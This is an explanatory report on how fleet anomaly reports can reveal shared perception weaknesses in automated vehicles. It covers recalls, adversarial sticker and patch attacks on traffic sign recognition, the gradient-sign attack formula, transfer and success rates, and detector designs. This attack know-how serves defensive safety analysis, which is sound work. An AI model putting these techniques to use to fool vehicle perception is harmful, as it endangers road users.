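# Reporting perception anomalies in automated vehicles: what fleet data can reveal about shared weaknesses

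## Why vehicles of the same model can fail in the same way

An automated vehicle's perception software turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects, signs and lanes, which the vehicle uses to steer, brake and accelerate. Sometimes the list is wrong or contradicts itself. For example, it may omit a stop sign or show a closed lane as open. Such an event is a perception anomaly, whatever its cause. Manufacturers usually install the same perception software in every vehicle of a model, so a scene that produces an error in one vehicle may produce it in thousands. An error that the same input causes in every vehicle with the same perception software is a shared weakness. If each vehicle sends its manufacturer anomaly reports, which record the anomalies it encounters, the reports from a whole fleet may reveal a shared weakness before it has caused many crashes.

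In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 of its driverless taxis. (A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect, and software defects are often fixed with an update.) Some of the taxis had driven into closed freeway construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, and the software had reportedly failed to recognize the closures, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In its filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo counted 3,871 driving systems and estimated that 100% of them had the defect. The taxis in both cities used the same driving system, although the cities are hundreds of miles apart.

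### From sensor data to a list of objects

Many automated vehicles carry cameras, lidar and radar, though Tesla's rely on cameras alone. Cameras record color and print, so they are the main way vehicles read signs and traffic lights. Lidar measures the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings by sending out laser pulses and timing the echoes. Radar works in much the same way with radio waves. It tracks speed and can detect objects that heavy rain, fog or dust would hide from a camera. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a stored map as another input, which helps where visibility is poor.

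A camera produces a grid of pixels, and a lidar produces a cloud of points. Neural networks search this raw data for patterns and assign a position and a class, such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", to what they find. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which engineers set by training it on examples. The system then merges the data from its different sensors, a step called sensor fusion. Waymo (2021) described this as a way to raise confidence in each detection, with lidar supplying depth and shape and the camera supplying visual features. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a newer design in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects together with their meaning.

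The list then goes to the planning software, which chooses a path and passes it to the controls. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, stress that these later stages take in the results of perception with little or no human oversight, so an early error can spread and grow. Such an error can occur even when the system detects the object. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts a fatal crash in which the system had detected a pedestrian about six seconds before the collision. The software kept switching the label among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", and the planning stage never found a reasonable way to avoid the person.

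Two copies of a network with the same parameters will, for practical purposes, give the same output for the same input. Two vehicles never receive quite the same input, because they approach a sign at different distances and angles, in different light, and perhaps with a smeared lens on one of them. A shared weakness therefore appears as a strong tendency across the fleet to make the same error, though some vehicles will pass the same spot without trouble.

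### One software version, many vehicles

Engineers train perception software centrally and copy the result to the vehicles. Waymo, for example, trains large "teacher" networks that are too big to run in a car and uses them to train smaller "student" networks that fit the onboard computer. The company tests an improved driving system in simulation and sends it to the fleet only after a safety review. Each such release is a software version, and it is identical in every vehicle that has installed it.

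Carmakers that sell to private owners work in a similar way. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, explained that vehicles need software updates throughout their lives and that manufacturers want to add functions, including driver assistance, to vehicles already on the road. Manufacturers send many of these updates wirelessly. Since owners do not all install an update on the same day, vehicles of the same model can run different versions at the same time. An analyst must therefore know which version each vehicle was running when an anomaly occurred.

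UN Regulation 156 helps explain this. It covers software updates and the systems for managing them, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Under the regulation, a manufacturer assigns an identification number to the software that matters for a vehicle's approval. The number should be unique for each software version in each vehicle type, according to the certification company UL, and an inspector can read it from the vehicle.

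Waymo's recall filings show how closely a defect can follow the software:

- For a recall of 3,067 driving systems, Waymo told NHTSA that the defect began with the release of August 20, 2025 and ended with that of November 5. It estimated that 100% of the systems in between had it.
- An earlier recall, after two of its vehicles had hit the same truck, covered all 444 systems with software older than the release of December 20, 2023, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) records.
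- A third, with 3,791 systems, took in both the fifth and the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system, again at 100%, according to the filing with NHTSA. New hardware does not necessarily end an old weakness.

The 100% figure is the manufacturer's estimate of the share of units that carry the defect. It does not measure how often the defect leads to an error, and a vehicle can have a weakness for years without encountering the scene that triggers it. Not every recall concerns perception, since a vehicle may recognize a situation correctly and still respond badly.

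The discovery of a weakness affects the whole fleet at once. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Days earlier, California had barred the taxis from its freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

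Vehicles of different brands may also share a weakness, because many carmakers buy their perception software from outside suppliers. One supplier, Mobileye, reported that by the end of 2025 its products had gone into about 1,400 vehicle models (counting variants by country and year), its chips were in more than 230 million vehicles, and it was working with more than 50 carmakers. Those vehicles do not all run the same version. The chips span several generations, and on the newer ones carmakers can customize how the car drives while keeping Mobileye's core perception technology. A shared weakness would lie in that core, and a carmaker looking only at reports from its own cars would see only part of the problem.

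Separately developed software can share weaknesses too. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues point out that developers across the field build on the same general-purpose vision networks and inherit their known vulnerabilities along with their strengths.

### Four causes of a wrong reading

A broken or dirty sensor is the simplest cause of a perception anomaly. Camera pixels die, lenses crack, lidar lasers lose power with age, and vibration or heat shifts sensors out of alignment. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sorted such faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, the sensor's own embedded software, and combinations of these. They count mud on a lidar window as environmental, but for reporting it belongs with broken sensors, because it affects one vehicle and cleaning that vehicle fixes it.

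Unusual surroundings can also mislead sensors that work as designed, without anyone intending it. Fog scatters laser light, and radar waves bounce between reflective surfaces and produce "ghost" objects that aren't there. Waymo (2026) redesigned its lidar partly because highly reflective signs could distort the point cloud around them and spray from wet freeways obscured the view. Safety engineers distinguish this cause from malfunctions of electronic systems, whose hazards are covered by ISO 26262. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation.

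A general software error is a mistake in the perception software that appears in ordinary scenes, in many places, when the sensors are working properly. The training data may have contained too few scenes of some kind, or a new release may handle some scenes worse than an older one did. These errors can be hard to distinguish from failures caused by unusual scenes. Freeway roadworks are rare on any single trip but common across a fleet, so the failures in San Francisco and Phoenix fit either description. If the manufacturer should have trained for the scene, it makes more sense to call the failure a software error.

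The last cause is a deliberate attack by means of an adversarial input, something in the scene that a person has designed to make perception software err, such as a patterned sticker on a sign. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, set out the basic recipe, which researchers first worked out on digital images:

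$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ the correct label, and $\theta$ the network's parameters. $J$ measures how wrong the network's output is. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering its value slightly would increase $J$, then changes it by the small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. The changes can be too faint for a person to notice, but they all push the network toward the same mistake. Identical software matters to an attacker because the result depends on $\theta$, which is the same in every vehicle that runs the same version.

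Patterns designed to mislead a network can cause much larger errors than random noise. Chen and colleagues altered the image of the car ahead in recorded driving videos and measured the resulting error in distance estimates by a network from OpenPilot, a commercial driver assistance product. When the car ahead was within 20 meters, random noise caused an average error of 0.30 meters, while the strongest designed pattern caused an average error of 34.45 meters. The researchers made these changes digitally. A printed pattern on a street has to work despite distance, glare and a changing angle, and other researchers have tested how well such signs do on the road.

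### Why one vehicle is not enough

If a vehicle's lidar suddenly detects objects only at short range, the cause could be an aging laser or fog. A missed stop sign is even harder for the vehicle to diagnose, because its own data contain no correct reading to compare with. Sensor fusion helps the vehicle keep driving safely, but it can make diagnosis harder. Possenti and colleagues note that when fusion methods give less weight to a degraded sensor, they hide the fault without identifying which sensor is faulty or why.

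Comparing a vehicle with others that passed the same sign can help locate the fault. If two hundred vehicles pass a sign in a day and only one misses it, the problem is probably in that vehicle. If most of them miss it, the cause is more likely the sign, the software, or a combination of the two. Each of the four causes should produce a roughly distinct pattern in the combined reports.

| Cause | Which vehicles report | Where | When it starts |
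|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or dirty sensor | One | Wherever it drives | When the part fails or gets dirty |
| Unusual but innocent scene | Many | One place, or one type of scene | With the weather, the roadworks or the new sign |
| General software error | Many, all with the affected version | Many places | Often with an update |
| Deliberate attack | Many with the same software | One place, or a few | When someone puts the object there |

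Real cases will be messier than the table. A snowstorm can dirty a thousand sensors in one morning, and a bad batch of cameras can look like a software error, since the affected vehicles will be of the same model and age. It is harder still to tell an attack from an innocent scene, because both leave almost the same pattern, with many vehicles suddenly starting to report anomalies in one place. Fleet data can narrow the search to one street corner and one week, but someone has to look at the images or inspect the sign to find out whether the cause was deliberate.

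### Who notices, and who wants the reports

Who can notice an anomaly depends partly on who is driving. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* explains the usual scale, which comes from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the human driver must keep watching the road and remains fully responsible. At Level 3 the system drives and the human must take over when prompted. Level 4 needs no human driver within a limited service area, and Level 5 needs none anywhere. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses the term "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task. In a Level 2 car, a driver who brakes for a sign that the software missed leaves a useful trace of the error. A driverless taxi has no driver to leave that trace, so the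 error has to be caught by the taxi's own checks, by its passengers or in a later review of its data.

Manufacturers want to find weaknesses early and repair them cheaply. Waymo already uses a program called the Critic to search its fleet's driving logs for poor behavior, and engineers then train and test a correction. This is close to anomaly reporting, but the Critic looks at how the vehicle drove, so it could miss a harmless perception error. Manufacturers also have reasons to keep their findings private, since competitors, journalists and lawyers would want to see them.

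A perception supplier would gain the most from reports covering several car brands, but it depends on carmakers to pass them on. The technical channel already exists. In 2025 Mobileye gathered 34.5 billion miles of road data for its maps from what it estimates were over 8 million vehicles, which sent small packets containing only selected information about the road. Fleet operators, the companies that run taxis or delivery vans, want to know quickly which streets to avoid and which vehicles to pull from service. Waymo both develops and operates its vehicles, so its operators and developers can communicate directly, but fewer outsiders would see a problem.

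A regulator wants evidence that a defect affects a whole vehicle model, in a form it can compare across manufacturers. Crashes trigger US reporting requirements, so NHTSA may never learn through them about a sign that a thousand vehicles misread without colliding. The pedestrians and drivers whom the cameras film have no contract with any of these parties. They benefit if the vehicles become safer, but a report precise enough to locate a misread sign can also reveal that a person was on that street at that minute.

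Making a fleet safer after one wrong reading takes six steps: notice, report, combine, confirm, repair and disclose. For example, if a vehicle misreads a speed limit sign with a sticker on it, it has to detect that the reading conflicts with its map or other sensors, and report the event with the place, time and software version. The manufacturer combines that report with those of other vehicles that passed the sign, including the many that detected no conflict, and confirms the suspected weakness by reproducing the error. It then repairs the software, and may have the sign cleaned in the meantime. Finally, it discloses the weakness to the regulator and to other companies whose vehicles may run the same software. Information lost in the early steps is the hardest to recover. If every copy of the software misreads the sign with full confidence, and no vehicle has a second source to contradict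 it, the manufacturer will have no reports to combine.

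## How far one adversarial input works across different vehicles

Fleet reports can reveal a shared weakness only if the same input fools many vehicles. Researchers can easily fool a neural network on their own computers, but a production car is harder to fool because outsiders cannot inspect its network, its camera moves, and other software decides what to do with each detection. The best measurements concern traffic sign recognition, a driver assistance function that reads signs through a windshield camera and shows them on the dashboard.

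An attacker can try to hide a real sign, for example with stickers that make the software miss it, or fake one with a printed object that the software mistakes for a sign. Neither idea is new. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first time altered signs fooled a commercial recognition system, and sticker attacks on public networks came earlier. These early demonstrations usually involved a single car or network, so they did not show how widely one altered sign would work.

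### Thirty attempts to hide a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published hiding attacks on commercially available cars. They used four models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four they tested. One car could read only STOP signs, two could read only speed limit signs, and one could read both.

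The researchers chose three attacks, RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), because each had already fooled networks other than the one it was designed on. The software in the cars is secret, so they prepared each attack on two public stand-ins, called surrogates, of different design: YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two surrogates and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations, and the team drove each one three times. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car reached a STOP sign or as it passed a speed limit sign.

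The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which the attack hid the sign.

| Attack | Success on other networks in the original paper | Surrogate | Car 1, STOP | Car 2, STOP | Car 2, speed limit | Car 3, speed limit | Car 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2 | 18.9% | Faster R-CNN | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB | 46.1% | YOLO v5 | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
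| SIB | 46.1% | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE | 89.8% | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE | 89.8% | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful combinations hid the STOP sign from Car 2 every time, but neither method hid a speed limit sign from the same car. The laboratory rates also predicted poorly which attacks would work. FTE had the highest laboratory rate and had fooled one unnamed production car in its designers' own test, but it failed in all ten of its combinations here. RP2 had the lowest laboratory rate and produced one of the two successes.

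Poor copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain these results. The attacks' designers had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks and tested them under the original conditions. Their versions of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates, and their version of SIB did considerably better than the original.

The split within Car 2 matters for reading fleet reports because a weakness can affect one software function but not a very similar one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the detection of different signs separately. Chen and colleagues saw a similar contrast between two networks. The method that caused the largest errors in one network's estimates of the distance to the car ahead barely affected the other network's detection of stop signs. Plain random noise disrupted that detection much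 more.

The study has several limits:

- The team tested one car of each model. The results therefore cannot show whether a second car of Car 2's model would also have missed the STOP sign.
- Three runs per combination is few. An attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. The low overall rate is much firmer than any single zero in the table.
- The cars drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage, on sunny afternoons. Rain, darkness and normal road speeds could change the results in either direction.
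- No map contained the temporary signs, so stored map data could not have rescued a reading. On a public road it might.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading vehicles sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every sale by the five brands on their list, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands. It is a better measure of the brands' market share than of how many cars would behave like those tested.

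### Transfer from one network to another

An attack prepared on a surrogate network works on a car only if it causes the same mistake in the car's network, which researchers call transfer. Attacks can transfer because networks that learn similar tasks from similar images rely on similar edges, textures and shapes, so a pattern that imitates or disrupts those features in one network may do the same in another.

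Two vehicles with the same software version run the same network, so an attack does not need to transfer between networks to work on both. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested altered signs within and across four sign recognition networks. Signs that had already fooled a network fooled it again almost every time. They fooled other networks at most 74% of the time, and signs prepared on three of the networks had limited success against the fourth, which had a different design. An attack can therefore be highly reliable within one software version and much less reliable outside it.

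How well an attack transfers also depends on the pattern. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several fake STOP signs on eight networks in 1,000 simulated scenes. An SIB pattern succeeded 98.6% of the time on the network it was made for, but no more than about 20% on any of the other seven, and usually less than 5%. The paper's own pattern averaged 82.7% across all eight because it relied less on fine detail peculiar to one network. If attackers adopt such patterns, an altered sign will produce errors in many vehicle models at once, and reports will point to the location more clearly than to the software.

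An adversarial pattern that works on one vehicle may fail on another with a different camera. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) photographed identical scenes with a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera, and found that differences in the recorded pixels can affect whether a pattern works. Even successive pictures from one camera differed. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) tested attacks designed to work with only one image processor, the component that turns raw sensor data into a picture. These attacks fooled the network behind a different hardware processor in fewer than 8% of cases. A carmaker that changes its camera supplier halfway through a production run may therefore have two groups of cars with the same software but different weaknesses.

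Camera position can matter as well. The adversarial input in *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) is a picture on the road surface that looks like a solid object from one particular height and distance. In simulation, a picture designed with one network fooled four others. It worked every time from 9 meters away against the most susceptible network, but only at about 6 meters against the least susceptible. Because the illusion depends on camera height, a sedan might brake hard at the picture while a van with the same software drove over it normally. An analyst who saw reports only from sedans could wrongly blame the sedan's software.

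### Cars that remember signs

Weak transfer is one explanation for the low success rate on production cars. Wang and colleagues found another in how the cars handle a sign after detecting it. They showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the spot where it had stood. Three of the four cars acted as if the sign were still there in every run. They had stored the sign and its position and discarded both only after passing the spot. Ordinary object tracking, by contrast, usually keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

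This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. To hide a sign, an attack must work during the whole approach, because a single correct detection is enough for the car to store it. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. Suppose that the approach contains $m$ intervals, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and that an attack works in each interval with probability $p$. Its overall chances are then:

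$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^m \qquad\qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-p)^m$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, the chance of hiding a sign is about 3% and the chance of faking one is about 97%. Wang and colleagues use a more general formula in which $p$ can change with distance. They applied it to printed attacks they had filmed outdoors and run on six public networks. The three hiding attacks worked in 39.1% of frames on average, but this fell to 12.6% when the researchers allowed for memory. For SIB, which comes in both forms, the estimates with memory were 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one.

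The formula also suggests that the slow speed on the garage roof helped the cars. Over the last 30 meters, a car at 5 mph has about 13 one-second chances to detect a sign, while a car at 25 mph has fewer than three. An attack that works in 90% of such intervals would hide the sign from the slow car about a quarter of the time and from the faster car about three-quarters of the time. The 6.67% may be too low for normal driving, unless speed blurs the pattern and weakens the attack.

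Memory is an uncertain explanation for two reasons. First, the formula treats intervals as independent, but a network that misses a sign at 20 meters will often miss it at 15 meters too, which shrinks the gap between hiding and faking. Second, the road results do not fit the explanation well. Car 1, the only car without memory, should have been the easiest to fool, but it resisted all six attacks. Car 2 had memory and was the only car to fail. Memory probably protects cars against weak attacks, but something else in the software must explain why these two cars differed.

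Tests of fake signs on production cars are consistent with the prediction. Ma and colleagues drove cars from two leading brands past posters designed to make the software detect a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. They made ten passes in each setting and moved the car away after each one to clear its memory. The wrong sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. The posters looked more like artwork to people, and only 21% of the 121 survey participants took the images for the real sign.

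The contrast between 97% and 6.67% has more than one cause. Ma and colleagues used a newer method and different cars, and they made the cars detect fake signs, while Wang and colleagues hid real ones. Ma and colleagues also judged success by the display, so their road test does not show that either car would have braked. In a simulator, their fake STOP sign made the vehicle stop unnecessarily in all ten runs. Three earlier patterns never made it stop, which the researchers attribute mainly to the software recognizing them at too short a range to react in time.

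A fake sign adds an entry to the vehicle's records, with a time and position that someone can later compare with a map, but a hidden sign leaves no entry.

### Whether two cars of one model agree

None of these road tests compared two cars of the same model, and there appears to be no direct evidence that such cars respond alike to an adversarial input. The closest substitute is a study that involved no attack, *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*. Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) picked three 2018 Tesla Model 3s at random from a car-sharing service and put each through the same tasks. In one task, the car approached a simulated construction site at 25 mph, where a yellow line and a row of traffic cones closed its lane.

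Two of the cars avoided the cones in all ten of their runs. The third headed for them in all ten, and the driver had to be ready to steer away. The first two had the same software version, while the third had a later version, a newer driving computer and all-wheel drive. Three cars are too few to show which of these differences mattered, or whether the third car had its own fault. The third car's owner had noticed similar problems with earlier software versions after charging it. Still, the label "2018 Model 3" would have been a poor predictor of behavior at the cones, so an anomaly report should record both the hardware and the software version.

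The two cars with matching software sometimes behaved differently, both from each other and from one run to the next. At the cones, one warned the driver in six of its ten runs and the other in seven. On a sharply curving track without lane markings, one car gave its first warning in the same zone in nine of ten runs, while the other gave its warnings in two zones about 600 feet apart. Light may have contributed, because the researchers tested the cars on different days and measured different sky brightness for each.

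These results show how much the cars' behavior can vary even when nobody is trying to deceive them. If a warning comes in six runs out of ten under near-identical conditions, one car passing a suspicious sign without trouble is weak evidence of how the others will respond. However, Bauchwitz and Cummings studied steering and driver alerts, and a strong adversarial pattern might produce more uniform errors than a row of cones.

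### Weaknesses carried by a common supplier

Vehicle models that use the same supplier's software can share a weakness without any transfer between networks. In 2020, the security company McAfee reported that its researchers had altered a 35 mph sign with a small piece of tape, and that two Tesla models from 2016, a Model S and a Model X, read it as 85 mph. Both had a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera. With cruise control set to follow the detected limit, a car began to accelerate toward 85 mph before the driver braked.

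At the time, Mobileye's camera system was in more than 40 million vehicles. McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, and in very limited testing the altered sign did not fool it. The weakness therefore seems to have been limited to an earlier generation of the camera. Mobileye said its newer versions handled such signs, but neither company had announced plans to correct the older cameras, so the weakness was likely to remain in them.

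Both affected models were Teslas, so the experiment shows a weakness shared between models of one brand. *Hardware Accelerators for Autonomous Cars* (2024) lists Ford, NIO, Volkswagen, BMW and Nissan among the carmakers that have worked with Mobileye to use its EyeQ chips. A weakness shared across these brands is plausible, but McAfee did not test for one. Outsiders would struggle to predict which cars to compare, because Mobileye keeps most of its algorithms secret. A regulator that received reports from several carmakers could look for shared weaknesses directly, provided each report included the supplier and version of the perception software.

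Cars from two brands can also fail on the same input when nobody designed it to fool them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested automatic braking at night in a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester, using a dummy that crossed the road in various kinds of clothing. Zino (2025) reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it only once. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, which are meant to make a person easier to see.

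IIHS suspected that the hardware was inadequate or that the detection algorithms were too brittle to handle the varied appearance of pedestrians at night. The test shows that reflective clothing, which road workers wear every night, can defeat the systems of two brands and leave a third almost unaffected, though it does not establish whether the two affected cars had a supplier in common. Combined reports from the three fleets would have revealed this difference between brands. Reports from the Honda fleet alone might have suggested that the scene was too dark for any car.

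### Attacks on newer driving systems

Adversarial inputs can affect both end-to-end and vision-language driving systems, although most of the evidence comes from simulators, recorded drives and small test vehicles. An end-to-end system uses one network, or several trained together, to turn camera images directly into a planned path. A vision-language system adds a language model that describes the scene and reasons about it in words before choosing an action. Many newer systems use these designs instead of passing a list of objects to separate planning software.

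The mildest results come from tests on recorded drives. *Off the Rails* (2026) added a physical-style patch to the camera images and measured how end-to-end planners changed their intended path. In the drive it examined most closely, the patch mainly led to frontal collisions and never sent the car off the road or into oncoming lanes. Across all the drives, the patch lowered one planner's overall score by at most 3.3%. But that planner did badly when the researchers altered the whole image digitally, so it was not robust in general. Recorded drives also cannot show how an error grows, because the next image is the same whatever the planner decides.

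In a closed-loop test, each steering decision changes what the camera sees next, so a small error can build up or correct itself. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports such a test with a small model car. By changing the image on a phone screen in the car's view, the researchers made it steer left, straight or right as they chose, and it followed the full sequence in both test settings. Without the images, it drove almost perfectly straight. The attack therefore controlled the car's direction continuously rather than causing only a single wrong reading. However, a model car indoors differs greatly from a full-size vehicle with several cameras and emergency braking.

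*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that its camouflage patterns could make several vision-language systems produce wrong driving commands across different viewpoints and scenarios, even though such systems can reason about what makes sense in a scene.

Printed adversarial patches are becoming more robust. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches still worked after printing and in real street scenes, where distance and light had weakened many earlier designs. No comparable road test has yet measured how end-to-end or vision-language systems in production cars respond to such patches. If one of these systems fails, the vehicle may have no misread sign or missing object to record, and the error may be visible only in the path it took.

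## How one vehicle notices and records a perception anomaly

A vehicle has no correct reading to compare with its own, so it can detect a perception anomaly only indirectly, when two pieces of information conflict or when something happens that would be unlikely if perception were working. An anomaly detector is a program that looks for these signs. *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Abrar and Hariri, 2023) describes a common design. The detector compares current data with a stored model of normal behavior, gives the data an abnormality score between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

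Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also produces more false alarms. Describing a detector therefore requires both its detection rate, which is the share of real anomalies that trigger an alarm, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of cases with correct perception that trigger one.

### Checks against other sensors, earlier frames and the map

A detector can compare readings from camera, lidar and radar and flag the places where they conflict, such as where the camera reports a pedestrian and the lidar measures empty road. This method misses errors in anything that only one sensor can read. For example, vehicles read signs mainly by camera, so a speed limit sign altered with tape may cause no conflict.

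Sensors also disagree in ordinary driving. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an existing detector that matches objects in camera images with objects in lidar data. They tested it on simulated traffic in which a malicious vehicle shared false lidar data with its neighbors. The detector caught about 80% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of about 26%. Distant objects caused many of the false alarms, because either sensor may measure them inaccurately.

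When a camera and radar disagree, neither the disagreement nor the fused result is enough to identify which sensor is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five published fusion programs on recorded drives, disturbing one sensor at a time. Blurred or distorted camera images made the results much worse. False radar data did much less harm because the programs depend mainly on the camera and filter the sparse radar points. A faulty camera may therefore cause errors in the fused object list even when the radar is right, so a detector should compare the two sensors' readings before fusion. If one sensor's readings changed abruptly while the other's stayed steady, the first sensor is more likely to be wrong.

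Another check compares successive images or object lists and flags any object that appears, vanishes or changes class without a physical explanation. The software that kept relabeling a pedestrian before a fatal crash would have triggered such a check. The check misses stable errors, such as a sign that the software misreads the same way in every frame. Some sudden changes are real, as when a child runs out from behind a parked van.

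A third comparison uses the vehicle's position to check current detections against the signs and lanes on the stored map. The detector reports any expected sign that is missing and any detected sign that the map does not show. This is one of the few ways to notice a hidden sign, because the map can show a sign that the camera cannot see. However, maps leave out pedestrians, other vehicles and most temporary signs, and they go out of date. If a city removes a stop sign, every passing vehicle may report a conflict even though its perception is correct.

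### Low confidence and unfamiliar scenes

Neural networks usually attach a confidence score to each detection. An anomaly detector can use these scores, or the numbers inside the network, to estimate how uncertain the network is or how much a scene differs from its training data. These estimates are well suited to flagging fog, rare vehicles and odd road layouts.

Uncertainty is a less reliable warning against adversarial inputs, because an attacker can design them to produce confident errors. In one of the attacks by Zhang and colleagues, nonexistent vehicles received confidence scores above 0.8 out of 1. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026), written for an EU-funded project, therefore treats uncertainty as one warning among several. Another check compares the boxes drawn around objects with the classes assigned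 to every pixel in the same image. If an adversarial patch disrupts only one of these tasks, the results no longer match.

### People, second networks and nearby vehicles

When a driver brakes or steers against the system, or a remote operator takes over a driverless taxi, a detector marks that moment for review. This signal does not depend on the perception software, but it misses every error that the person did not notice or did not need to correct. The detector also marks many actions unrelated to perception, such as a driver changing lanes to reach an exit.

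The vehicle's motion can provide a related signal. Abrar and Hariri used a mathematical model to calculate how a car should move sideways and turn for a given steering angle, and collected data from a small robotic car while a laser blinded its depth camera. This approach needs no object list, so it could suit end-to-end systems, whose errors may show only in the car's path. But it would miss a car running a hidden stop sign at a steady speed, because that motion is physically normal.

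A manufacturer can also install a second network that receives the same sensor data but does not control the car, and record when the two networks disagree. Tesla used this method, called shadow mode, for a new network in its customers' cars, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021). A disagreement does not show which network is right, and the method misses errors that both networks make, which are likely when both were trained on the same images.

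Finally, vehicles can compare what they see with what their neighbors see. In the system that Zhang and colleagues designed, each vehicle uses its lidar to draw a map of the surrounding road, marking each area as free, occupied or unknown. It sends the map to nearby vehicles, and every vehicle makes two checks:

1. It looks for areas that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied.
2. It merges the maps and compares them with its list of detected objects. An object in a free area is probably false, and an occupied area without an object probably means that the software has missed something.

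The maps come from simple geometry (finding the ground and grouping the points above it), so they don't necessarily repeat the object detection network's errors. They don't show what is on a sign. The check also needs at least one honest vehicle with a view of the spot, so it can't work on an empty road.

### How well detectors perform in tests

The best recent result comes from *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), whose detector compares images across both cameras and frames. It uses three forward cameras with overlapping views. For each moment, it takes the three current images and the three from one frame earlier, and condenses each image into 64 numbers. One part of the network then looks for inconsistencies between cameras, and another looks for inconsistencies over time. The detector labels the result as normal or as one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves that disturb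 the camera's stabilizer, digitally added patterns that make software detect nonexistent objects, or colored strips caused by electromagnetic interference.

The researchers trained AD² on 11,210 samples from the driving simulator CARLA and tested it on 4,450 samples from a different route, of which 1,780 were normal. They compared it with earlier methods on the same data. The table shows the share of attacked samples each method labeled with the correct attack and the share of normal samples it mislabeled as attacked.

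| Method | Blur | False objects | Interference | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD² | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CyberDet, a larger neural network | 100% | 99.3% | 95.7% | 2.5% |
| Measure of image sharpness | 100% | 0% | 12% | 10.2% |
| Measure of unfamiliar input | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.3% |

The last row shows that a detection rate can be misleading on its own. The measure of unfamiliar input detected every case of interference only because it labelled almost everything that was not blurred as interference, including 99.3% of the normal samples.

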